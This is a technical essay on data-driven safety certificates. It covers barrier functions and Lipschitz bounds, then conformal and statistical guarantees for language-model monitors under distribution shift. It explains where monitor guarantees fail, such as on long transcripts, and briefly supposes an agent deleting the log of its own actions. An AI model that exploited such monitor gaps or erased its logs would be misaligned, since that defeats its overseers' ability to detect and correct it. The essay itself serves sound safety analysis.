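This limits how much the next temperature depends on the current one, not how fast the tank heats or cools. The tank went from 4 degrees to 2, and from 5 to 2.5. If *L* = 1, a tank that starts at 4.5 degrees must have a next temperature between 2 and 2.5. If *L* = 50, its next temperature could be anywhere between −22.5 and 27.

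Every state the certificate covers must also be close enough to a sample. A set of samples is an epsilon-net for a region if every state in the region lies within a distance *ε* of some sample. The eleven starting temperatures form an epsilon-net with *ε* = 0.5 for the range from 0 to 10 degrees.

### Barrier functions

A safety claim usually concerns everything a system will do in the future. A barrier function reduces it to a condition on single states. It gives each state *x* a number *h*(*x*), and the engineers try to certify that the system can stay forever in the set *C* of states where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, study systems whose state changes over time at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the control input. A barrier function is valid if, at every state in a region that contains *C*,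 some permitted input satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes as the system moves. The function *α* is increasing, with *α*(0) = 0, for example *α*(*h*) = *h*. The system may move toward the edge of *C*, but the permitted speed shrinks to zero as it approaches the edge.

In one of their examples, two aircraft must stay at least 0.5 units apart. The obvious choice for *h*, the distance minus 0.5, isn't valid because two aircraft exactly 0.5 apart and flying toward each other will get closer whatever the pilots do. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. The set *C* therefore has to be smaller than the set *S* of all states that meet the distance rule.

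### From samples to a certified set

Robey and colleagues assume that the engineers know *f* and *g*, and they learn *h* from recordings of an expert who keeps the system safe. Each data point is a state *x<sub>i</sub>* with the input *u<sub>i</sub>* that the expert chose there. They draw a ball of radius *ε* around every expert state, small enough to stay inside *S*. The balls together form a region *D*, and the expert states are an epsilon-net for it by construction. They then surround *D* with a thin layer *N*, cover the layer with a net of sample points of radius *ε̄*, and label those points unsafe. These points need no expert input, so a computer can generate them.

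The learned function has to clear a margin at every sample:

$$h(x_i)\ge\gamma_{\text{safe}}\ \text{ at expert states},\qquad h(x_i)\le-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{ at samples in }N$$

It also has to satisfy the barrier condition at each expert state, using the expert's own input, with a margin *γ*<sub>dyn</sub> to spare.

These margins extend the result to the states between samples. Any state *x* in the layer has a sample *x<sub>i</sub>* within *ε̄*, and if *L<sub>h</sub>* is a Lipschitz constant for *h*, then

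$$h(x)\le h(x_i)+L_h\|x-x_i\|\le-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}+L_h\bar\varepsilon$$

The right side is negative whenever *ε̄* < *γ*<sub>unsafe</sub>/*L<sub>h</sub>*, so *h* is negative throughout the layer. By the same reasoning, *h* is at least zero around the expert states if *ε* ≤ *γ*<sub>safe</sub>/*L<sub>h</sub>*. The barrier condition holds throughout *D* if *ε* ≤ *γ*<sub>dyn</sub>/*L<sub>q</sub>*, where *L<sub>q</sub>* limits how fast the difference between the condition's two sides can change. Under that bound, the input from the nearest expert state also satisfies the condition at states in *D* that the expert never visited.

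The certificate applies to *C*, which lies inside *D*, so every certified state is within *ε* of a state the expert visited. Safe states elsewhere in *S* remain uncertified.

The samples in the layer are needed to keep *C* inside *D*. Without them, the constant function *h* = 1 would pass every test, since it is positive everywhere and never decreases. The set where *h* ≥ 0 would then contain every state, including collisions. Many states in the layer may be harmless, but labelling them unsafe forces *h* to change sign before the edge of the region the data cover.

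Near the edge, the two margins can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose both margins are 0.5 and both nets have radius 0.1, so *L<sub>h</sub>* must be below 5. If an expert state lies 0.15 from an unsafe sample, *h* has to fall from 0.5 to −0.5 over that distance. That takes a slope of 6.7, so no function can meet both margins and stay within the limit. Robey and colleagues therefore drop the safe margin for expert states closer than (*γ*<sub>safe</sub> + *γ*<sub>unsafe</sub>)/*L<sub>h</sub>* to an unsafe sample, which creates a buffer where *h* can have either sign. The buffer is always wider than the two net radii combined, so sparser data leave a smaller certified set.

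### Tests on simulated systems

Robey and colleagues checked all these conditions for a system with two state variables. The expert circled the origin at a distance of about 0.3, and the nets had radii of 0.017 and 0.033. With the margins they chose, the slope of *h* could be at most 6 at safe samples and 9 at unsafe ones, and *L<sub>q</sub>* could be at most 0.6. The learned function passed at every sample. It certified a ring between radius 0.23 and 0.40, about half the area of *D*. The system also returned to the ring from starting points well outside *D*, which the theorem does not guarantee.

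Their check has a gap because it uses each function's slope at the sample as the local Lipschitz constant, whereas the theorem requires the steepest slope anywhere in the sample's ball. The published check therefore assumes that no function is steeper elsewhere in the ball than at the sample. They had a formula for *h* and knew the dynamics, so they could have calculated a true upper limit on the slope instead.

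The two-aircraft system has six state variables. Robey and colleagues learned one barrier function from an automatic controller's flights from 400 random starting states, and another from people steering the aircraft in a browser simulation. Both functions kept the aircraft apart for every starting position tested, but these tests were simulated, and the team did not carry out the explicit check they had done for the smaller system. A follow-up paper, *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021), allows for errors in the model of the dynamics and in the state estimated from camera images, but its conditions still depend on the density of the data and on Lipschitz constants.

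Often nobody knows the equations of motion. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, replace them with recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an input and the next state, and with a Lipschitz constant *L* for the unknown dynamics. They join neighboring samples into triangles and learn a function *W* that is linear on each triangle and at most zero on the safe set. At every corner *x* of triangle *i*, with recorded next state *x*<sup>+</sup>, the function must satisfy

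$$W(x^+)-\gamma_i W(x)+b\,L\,c_i<0$$

Here *b* limits the slope of *W*, *c<sub>i</sub>* is the size of the triangle, and *γ<sub>i</sub>* is a non-negative number that the method chooses for each triangle. If the corner is safe, the next state must be safe by a margin of at least *bLc<sub>i</sub>*, which covers all the states inside the triangle. The resulting guarantee involves no probabilities, provided that *L* is correct.

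Strong and colleagues used 441 transitions for a linear system with two state variables and *L* = 0.58, and 10,201 for a nonlinear one with *L* = 4.05. They spaced the 10,201 transitions 0.02 apart on a square 2 units wide, but their bound still allowed an error of up to 0.11 for interpolation between the corners of a triangle.

The margin also rules out some safe systems. A frictionless pendulum swings to the same height forever, so a state on the edge of its safe set moves along the edge and never inward. The method cannot certify such a set with any finite amount of data.

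### How the number of samples grows

If each of *d* state variables ranges from 0 to 1, engineers need ten values per variable, or 10<sup>*d*</sup> samples, to have a sample within 0.05 of every state in each coordinate. Lipschitz arguments often use straight-line distance instead, which requires a finer grid because small differences in many coordinates add up.

| State variables | Within 0.05 in every coordinate | Within 0.05 in a straight line |
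|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 225 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | about 240 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 1,100 trillion |

A system that changes more sharply needs even more samples. If *L* doubles and the margins stay the same, the radius has to halve, which multiplies the number of samples by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten.

Certification needs fewer samples deep inside the safe set than near its edge, because a state far from the edge can move a long way in one step without leaving the set. In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025) use this fact to divide the safe set into 32 layers with different sampling densities, which reduces the requirement for a two-dimensional example from about 2.8 million samples to 274,000. They acknowledge that the number still grows exponentially with the dimension.

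In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) tried an earlier Lipschitz-based method on a model of an electric motor with two state variables. The method needed 257,149 random samples to certify safety with 99% confidence. On a system with four variables, even 10<sup>19</sup> samples gave no useful guarantee.

The samples also have to be in the right places. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, note that these methods require engineers to start the system repeatedly from chosen states, which is mainly practical in a simulator. A log of normal operation contains only the states the system visited. For systems that move continuously, the gaps between measurement times also matter, and *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) adds a further margin to account for them.

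### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

Every pair of readings in the tank's record gives a slope of exactly 0.5, so an engineer who estimates *L* from them gets 0.5 whether or not the relay is faulty. If the faulty relay's extra 20 degrees phase in over a range of a tenth of a degree, the true constant is about 200. The estimate implies that a tank at 4.5 degrees cools to 2.25, but the faulty tank heats to 22.25.

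Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest estimating the constant for the dynamics by sampling many pairs of states and taking the steepest slope between them. They note that this gives a lower bound, but their proof needs an upper bound. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) also estimates its constants from data. Strong and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat *L* as known because many estimation methods exist. But an estimate is safe only if the samples include the steepest part of the system or the engineers add a large enough allowance for missing it, and engineers cannot verify either condition from the record alone.

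The Lipschitz constant thus determines which systems the data may be informative about, and engineers have to justify it using something other than the data. They might derive it from the physics of the device, for example, or from an inspection that rules out a faulty relay.

The learned function *h* is easier to handle because engineers have its formula. For a neural network with common activation functions, multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Robey and colleagues warn that this bound is quite loose, which requires a denser net of data points. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known.

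### Structure that reduces the data

The sample counts in the table apply to a system that can reach every combination of its state variables, and many systems cannot. If two underlying quantities determine all ten of a machine's sensor readings, the readings lie on a two-dimensional surface, and the number of samples grows with the square of the precision instead of its tenth power. Similarly, Robey and colleagues note that expert demonstrations concentrate on a small part of the state space. Halving the width of the region in each of ten dimensions reduces the number of samples by a factor of 1,024.

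The certificate then holds only on that surface or in that smaller region. A broken sensor or a new operator can move the machine outside it, and the samples don't show that this could happen. The recorded data may also be low-dimensional because little happened during operation, as when the tank stayed at 2 degrees for a thousand minutes.

Knowledge of how the system works gives firmer support. Samari and colleagues discuss monotone systems, which preserve order. If a tank that starts warmer always stays at least as warm as one that starts cooler, and tanks starting at 4 and 5 degrees reach 2 and 2.5 degrees, then a tank starting at 4.5 must end up between 2 and 2.5. This conclusion needs no Lipschitz constant, and it rules out the faulty relay.

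Engineers can also divide a large system into parts. At the precision in the table's middle column, five machines with two state variables apiece need 500 samples in total (100 each), whereas a single machine with ten variables needs ten billion. If the machines affect one another, the samples for each must also include the influences from the others, and engineers must show that these influences do not build up. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* uses this approach to certify a network with infinitely many parts.

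### Smoothness in language models

If a language-model monitor's score on a tested harmful transcript clears its threshold by some margin, a Lipschitz certificate would guarantee that the monitor also flags every transcript close enough to that one. The Lipschitz constant would have to be small enough for this guarantee to be useful.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to build a Lipschitz bound into language models by limiting the weights throughout training. They first had to change the architecture, because standard self-attention, the component that relates tokens to one another, has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model's accuracy, they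 had to let the bound rise to 10<sup>264</sup>.

If a monitor's score on a tested transcript clears the threshold by 1 and the monitor's Lipschitz constant is 10, the verdict holds for every input within 0.1 of that transcript, measured between the numbers that represent the tokens. With a constant of 10<sup>264</sup>, that distance shrinks to 10<sup>−264</sup>, and the certificate in effect applies only to the tested transcript.

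The model's real sensitivity may be far lower, because the calculation compounds worst cases from layer to layer. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in the constrained model and 148,480 in the unconstrained one. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case, but this is again a measurement on samples, so it cannot replace an upper bound.

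The number of dimensions is also an obstacle. Newhouse and colleagues trained a much smaller model on Shakespeare, with a bound below 2, that represents each token internally as 256 numbers. A grid with ten values for each number would have 10<sup>256</sup> points. Real text surely produces only a tiny fraction of these combinations, but a certificate that relied on this would have to specify which ones.

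Even a monitor whose score changes smoothly could be wrong between samples, because the correct verdict can change abruptly. For example, changing one address in a transcript can turn a routine backup into a leak of company data. If the two transcripts are close in the monitor's measure of distance, the monitor will give them similar scores. A useful certificate would need a measure that places them far apart, and developers would have to justify that measure for transcripts they have not seen.

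Developers don't need smoothness if they accept a weaker claim. On the electric motor, Rickard and colleagues' own method used 1,000 sampled trajectories and no Lipschitz constant. It showed, again with 99% confidence, that a new trajectory has at most a 1% chance of being unsafe, as long as its starting state comes from the same distribution as those of the sampled trajectories.

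## Statistical guarantees and the need for overlap

Statistical guarantees for monitors have the same strength and limitation as Rickard and colleagues' guarantee for the electric motor. They apply to a monitor of any design, even one that behaves erratically between data points, but only if new transcripts arise in the same way as the tested ones.

In held-out testing, the simplest example, developers run the finished monitor on labelled transcripts that were not used to build it. If these are independent random draws from deployment, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, which gives the range of 1.2% to 3.1% for 20 misses in 1,000. In conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, developers instead choose an acceptable error rate and use calibration data to set the threshold.

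### A threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

The most common version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, present it for models that output a set of possible answers. For a monitor that gives each transcript a suspicion score, and a target miss rate *α*, it comes down to four steps:

1. Train the monitor on separate data, then leave it unchanged.
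2. Run it on *n* harmful calibration transcripts and record their scores.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and round *α*(*n* + 1) down to a whole number *k*. The threshold is the *k*-th lowest score.
4. Flag every new transcript that scores at or above the threshold.

With 1,000 transcripts and a target of 2%, *k* is 20. With fewer than 49 transcripts, *k* would be zero, and the monitor would have to flag everything.

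The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the same cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed archive. Suppose a new harmful transcript is exchangeable with the 1,000 calibration transcripts. The monitor misses it only if its score is among the 20 lowest of the 1,001 scores. Each of the 1,001 transcripts is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of a miss is at most 20/1,001, just under 2%.

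This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the monitor. A monitor that assigned scores at random would meet the same guarantee by flagging about 98% of all transcripts, including harmless ones.

The 2% is also an average over the calibration samples the developers could have drawn. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that about half of those samples give a threshold with an error rate above the target. In this example, about one sample in 20 would give a true miss rate above 2.8%. Developers who want more assurance can set the threshold at the 13th-lowest score instead of the 20th. The true miss rate is then at most 2% for at least 95% of calibration samples, but the lower threshold causes more false alarms.

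If deployment differs from the calibration data, the new transcript's rank is no longer equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 1,001. For example, if long transcripts tend to get low scores, they would fall among the 20 lowest more than 2% of the time. The error can also go the other way. In *Green SARC* (2026), a conformal limit calibrated on short conversations held for 98.8% of cases after a shift to long ones, against a target of 90%, so it rejected work needlessly. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that nobody can predict the direction of the error without further assumptions. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) found that the guarantee failed when its security agents moved to a different dataset, and stresses that the theory provides no certified warning of this.

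### Bounds without overlap

Deployment overlaps with the data when the conditions that occur in deployment also lie within the data's support. If the calibration process never produces long transcripts, overlap fails for them, but the data still limit the overall miss rate. Let *q* be the share of harmful deployment transcripts outside the support, *r* the miss rate inside it and *u* the miss rate outside it. The overall miss rate is

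$$R=(1-q)\,r+q\,u$$

The data provide an estimate of *r* but no information about *u*, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Therefore

$$(1-q)\,r\;\le\;R\;\le\;(1-q)\,r+q$$

If 5% of transcripts are long and the miss rate on short ones is 2%, this gives the earlier range of 1.9% to 6.9%, whose width is *q*. A finite test adds uncertainty about *r*, so a test on 1,000 short transcripts gives a wider range of about 1.1% to 7.9%. A test on 100,000 narrows it to about 1.8% to 7.0%, and more short transcripts can only bring it closer to the range of 1.9% to 6.9%.

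No analysis of the same data can narrow this range, because a monitor could have any overall miss rate within it and still behave identically on every short transcript. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proves the corresponding result for averages with missing observations, where the upper and lower bounds are equal only if the missing share is zero. Short transcripts are informative enough to support the claim that the monitor's miss rate is at most 7%, but not that it is at most 5%.

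Economists and medical statisticians face the same problem when some kinds of people never receive a treatment. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) generalizes worst-case bounds that Charles Manski and James Robins published around 1990, and lets analysts treat barely represented groups as if they were absent from the data. This widens the bounds but removes the noisiest part of the estimate, so the final range can be narrower once sampling error is included.

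Narrowing the 1.9%–6.9% range requires an assumption about long transcripts. Suppose the monitor's miss rate is 2% at every length up to 50,000 tokens, the long transcripts are spread evenly between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and the miss rate can rise or fall by at most one percentage point per 10,000 tokens. Then the monitor misses at most 4.5% of long transcripts, and the overall miss rate is between 1.9% and 2.1%. This narrower range depends almost entirely on the assumed limit on how fast the miss rate can change, which, like any Lipschitz constant, needs support from outside the data. A more cautious assumption, that long transcripts are at least as hard as short ones, would raise the lower end from 1.9% to 2% but leave the upper end at 6.9%.

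*Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (2026) distinguishes such a hole in the data from thin overlap, where relevant cases are rare but present. With thin overlap, estimates improve slowly but eventually reach the true value. With a hole, even infinite data would leave a range of possible values, which depends on the hole's size and the assumed smoothness.

### Bounds based on the size of the shift

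Developers can also limit the damage from a shift without knowing where it occurs, if they know how large it is. Total variation distance measures its size as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two processes give to any event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a shift of size *ρ* from the data-generating process *P* to deployment *Q* raises the guaranteed error rate by at most *ρ*. If 5% of harmful transcripts in deployment are long and the rest resemble the calibration data, *ρ* is 0.05. A threshold set for a 2% miss rate then guarantees a miss rate of at most 7%, almost the same as the 6.9% above.

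Barber and colleagues prove a bound that also handles gradual drift, where each calibration case *Z<sub>i</sub>* may come from a different distribution. The developers give each case a fixed weight *w<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1. If the cases are independent, the loss of validity is at most

$$2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_{TV}(Z_i,Z_{n+1}),\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{w_1+\dots+w_n+1}$$

where *Z<sub>n+1</sub>* is the new case. For example, each transcript could count 1% less than the next more recent one, so that one from 500 places back has less than 1% of full weight. Old data then have little influence, but the threshold depends on fewer cases and becomes less stable. On records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal intervals fell far below their 90% target for a substantial period, and the weighted version stayed close to it.

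For the long transcripts, this bound is about 10 percentage points, looser than the simpler one because of the factor of two. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares only the distributions of the scores. If long harmful transcripts had the same score distribution as short ones, the shift would not weaken the guarantee, but checking this requires long transcripts.

### Reweighting with the density ratio

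Suppose the developers add long transcripts to their calibration data, so that 10 of the 1,000 are now long. After another release, 20% of the harmful transcripts in deployment are long. The density ratio is how many times more likely a condition is in deployment than in the data:

$$w(x)=\frac{dQ}{dP}(x)$$

The ratio of deployment probability to calibration probability is 0.20/0.01 = 20 for long transcripts and 0.80/0.99 ≈ 0.81 for short ones. The ratio exists only if the deployment distribution *Q* is absolutely continuous with respect to the calibration distribution *P*, which means that every set of conditions with positive probability in deployment also has positive probability in the calibration data. If the calibration process could never produce long transcripts, computing their ratio would require dividing 0.20 by zero.

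Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the density ratio to restore the conformal guarantee. Imagine mixing the new transcript with the calibration transcripts and forgetting which one was new. If they were exchangeable, each would be equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, a transcript of a kind that is 20 times as common in deployment is proportionally more likely to be the new one. Its probability is

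$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x_{n+1})}$$

The monitor's threshold becomes the highest calibration score for which the new transcript's probability and the probabilities of all lower-scoring calibration transcripts add up to at most *α*. With equal weights, this is again the *k*-th lowest score.

The weights in the example add up to 1,000, so each long calibration transcript represents about 2% of deployment. With a 2% target, the threshold therefore can't be higher than the score of any long calibration transcript. If the new transcript is also long, its probability is 20/1,020, or 1.96%. The 0.04 percentage points left in the target are less than the weight of a single calibration case, so the threshold drops to the lowest score in the whole calibration set. The guarantee holds, but probably with many false alarms.

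Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings. They resampled the test cases to create a known shift and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the correct answer 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true density ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%. Ratios estimated from unlabelled test cases gave 91.0%. However, the measurements had only five features, and the proof requires the true ratio.

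Reweighting also assumes that, under each condition, the correct answers and the monitor's scores follow the same distribution as before. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes how this assumption fails in groups of language models that see one another's answers. When the other models unanimously gave the same wrong answer, validity fell from 90% to 74%. The questions had not changed, so their density ratio was 1 throughout and reweighting by it would have had no effect.

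### How much the reweighted data are worth

A few heavily weighted cases make a threshold less stable. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues use, converts *n* weighted cases into an equivalent number of ordinary ones, the effective sample size:

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

In the example, the numerator is 1,000². The ten long transcripts add 10 × 20² = 4,000 to the denominator and the 990 short ones add about 646, so the 1,000 transcripts are equivalent to about 215 unshifted ones. In the wing experiment, the same formula gave the effective sample size for weighted conformal prediction. Ordinary conformal prediction with that many unshifted cases varied almost exactly as much as the weighted version did with its full sample.

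Pournaderi's paper, from September 2026, shows when this figure is too optimistic. Earlier guarantees for a single calibration sample depended on the largest value of the density ratio. Pournaderi replaces it with two averages. One is the mean squared ratio in the data, *E<sub>P</sub>*[*w*²], which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The other is the average ratio over the worst part of deployment, meaning the fraction *α* of deployment where the ratio is highest. Writing *Λ*(*α*)/*α* for that average, the variance that governs the guarantee is

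$$\sigma_\alpha^2=\alpha^2E_P[w^2]+(1-2\alpha)\,\Lambda(\alpha)$$

In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the data and 1% of deployment, and the target error rate is 5%. The largest ratio is 21, but the ratio averages only 5.2 over the worst 5% of deployment, and the variance is a quarter of what the largest ratio would imply. Getting every case in the subgroup wrong would account for only a fifth of the permitted errors.

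For the coding agent's monitor, however, long transcripts make up 20% of deployment, more than the 2% target, so the average ratio over the worst 2% is 20. In the worst case, the 1,000 transcripts are worth only about 50, because ten long transcripts can make up a fifth of a sample of at most 50. This worst case arises when the monitor's misses are concentrated among the long transcripts. If its misses were unrelated to length, the right figure would be 215. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts do poorly on long ones, so developers would be wise to plan for 50.

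The following figures all assume that 20% of deployment is long.

| Long transcripts among 1,000 | Density ratio for long transcripts | Effective sample size | Worth if misses are concentrated among long transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 4 | 679 | about 250 |
| 10 | 20 | 215 | about 50 |
| 1 | 200 | 25 | about 5 |
| 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

Software can report a misleading effective sample size for the case in the bottom row. If the sample contains no long transcripts, all 1,000 weights are equal and the formula returns 1,000. Developers therefore have to check the deployment data for conditions missing from the sample before they trust the figure.

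### Abstaining where overlap is poor

Some methods offer no guarantee for cases that the data don't support. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) weights the calibration cases so that their average features match those of deployment, with a cap on every weight. When overlap is poor, the cap prevents a good match, so a selective version also chooses which deployment cases to keep, subject to a minimum share. The conformal guarantee then applies only to the cases kept. In tests on predicting molecular properties, the method cut the gap between promised and actual validity by more than half compared with existing approaches.

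The paper's error bound is the sum of two terms, one for the remaining mismatch in features and another inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size. Abstaining on unsupported cases helps because it reduces both. But the bound is very weak as a certificate. With an effective sample size of 215 and 95% confidence, the sample-size term alone allows an error of 42 percentage points. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

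Abstaining has another drawback for a safety monitor, because somebody has to deal with the remaining transcripts. If the monitor abstains on long sessions, the developers can send them to human reviewers or stop the agent at 50,000 tokens. Flagging every long session would also keep the miss rate within the limit, but it would raise a false alarm on every harmless one.

### Impossibility results for learning across domains

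Developers might hope to avoid all this by training a better monitor, using labelled transcripts from testing and unlabelled ones from deployment. Machine-learning researchers call this problem domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that might make it possible:

- The correct label for any given input is the same in both domains (the covariate shift assumption).
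- The unlabelled inputs in the two domains look similar, by a measure suited to the classifiers under consideration.
- Some classifier of the chosen type makes few errors in both domains.

Covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions are provably not enough for any learning algorithm to guarantee success without labels from deployment.

In one of their examples, the inputs are closely spaced points on a line. The labelled data contain only the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and deployment contains only the even-numbered points, all with label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point has two different labels. The two sets interleave so finely that any interval contains nearly the same share of each. Yet the threshold rule that fits the labelled data best is wrong on almost every point in deployment.

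The example has no overlap, but adding a tiny amount would not help. If each even-numbered point had a tiny probability of appearing in the labelled data, the density ratio would exist, but a sample of realistic size would still almost never contain one of those points. Ben-David and colleagues note that when the set of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, the two samples rarely share an input, so nearly any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. This applies to long transcripts, which rarely repeat word for word. Ben-David and colleagues also construct pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data in which reweighting greatly improves the classifier for one task and ruins it for the other.

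More assumptions make guarantees possible, but these guarantees often require many samples. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of samples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these can be unlabelled deployment samples, which are usually much easier to collect, and the number of labelled samples needed is about the same as in an ordinary learning problem.

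*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes three assumptions that together avoid the impossibility results: the labels follow covariate shift, the density ratio has a known limit, and nearby inputs usually have the same label. With enough labelled data from testing, few deployment cases then lack a labelled neighbor. The assumption about nearby inputs plays the same role as a Lipschitz constant and excludes the interleaved points. But *Domain adaptation* (2012) proves that even these assumptions may not be enough if the classifier has to come from a fixed class, as a small probe does. A simple classifier may be unable to get every region right, so its designers need deployment data to know which regions matter most.

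### Why recording more features reduces overlap

The covariate shift assumption becomes more plausible as developers record more about each transcript. Length alone doesn't determine how hard a transcript is to judge, but length, tools, programming language and type of task together might nearly determine it. However, recording more also reduces overlap, because a fuller description makes it easier to tell calibration transcripts from deployment transcripts.

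*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that overlap becomes more demanding as the number of features grows. The paper compares treated and untreated people, but the mathematics also applies to calibration and deployment data. Strict overlap requires that a case with any combination of features has at least a probability *η* of belonging to each group. No classifier can then tell the groups apart with accuracy above 1 − *η*. Suppose the groups are equally large, *η* is 5%, and the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 features, the group means can differ by at most 0.41 per feature on average. With 10,000 features, the limit is 0.04.

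Small differences between calibration and deployment data can together greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose each of several independent yes-or-no features is present in 50% of calibration transcripts and 60% of deployment transcripts. The density ratio for one feature is 1.2 when it is present and 0.8 when it is absent, so the mean squared ratio is 1.04. Each further feature multiplies the mean squared ratio by 1.04, so 1,000 transcripts have an effective sample size of about 676 with 10 features, 141 with 50 and 20 with 100. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, describe the same exponential growth in the mean squared ratio over the steps of a session. If each step differs this slightly between testing and deployment, independently of the others, a 100-step session reduces the effective sample size as much as 100 features do.

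Overlap is easier to achieve if a few features account for the whole shift. D'Amour and colleagues show that overlap in a summary of the features is sufficient when the summary captures every difference between the groups. For conformal prediction, Tibshirani and colleagues similarly suggest computing the density ratio from a few variables if everything else behaves the same once those variables are known. The calculation with 10 long transcripts used only length. It is correct if the long transcripts in the calibration data resemble the long ones in deployment in every other way that affects the monitor. If testers produced theirs by padding short sessions with harmless text, while long sessions in deployment come from agents working on large projects, the weights would be right for length but the miss rate could still be wrong.

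## Rare regimes and the amount of data they need

Overlap only requires that a condition can appear in the record, so a rare condition may still be missing. Suppose one harmful transcript in 2,000 shows an agent deleting the log of its own actions. Developers who draw 1,000 harmful transcripts at random have a 61% chance of getting none of this kind, which would leave them with nothing to reweight. Because the condition could have appeared, its absence still limits how common it can be. Absence sets no such limit for conditions with zero probability in the data.

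### The rule of three

If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three states that if an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n. The event can be anything, such as a failure or the appearance of a certain kind of transcript. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million runs. Lowering the bound to three failures in a million runs takes about a million trials without a failure.

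The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean. How strongly a clean result favors a lower rate over a higher one depends on the two rates being compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. A clean result is about 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

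Readers can't derive a bound from a reported zero unless they know *n* and what counted as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task, whereas Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. A bare "0%" may also be a small number rounded down.

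Repeating tasks also weakens the bound. If the 1,000 trials are 100 tasks run ten times each, and the ten runs of a task always pass or fail together, then the effective *n* is 100 and the bound is 3%. Salako and Zhao (2022) study this problem in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by treating the chance of a failure right after another failure as a separate unknown.

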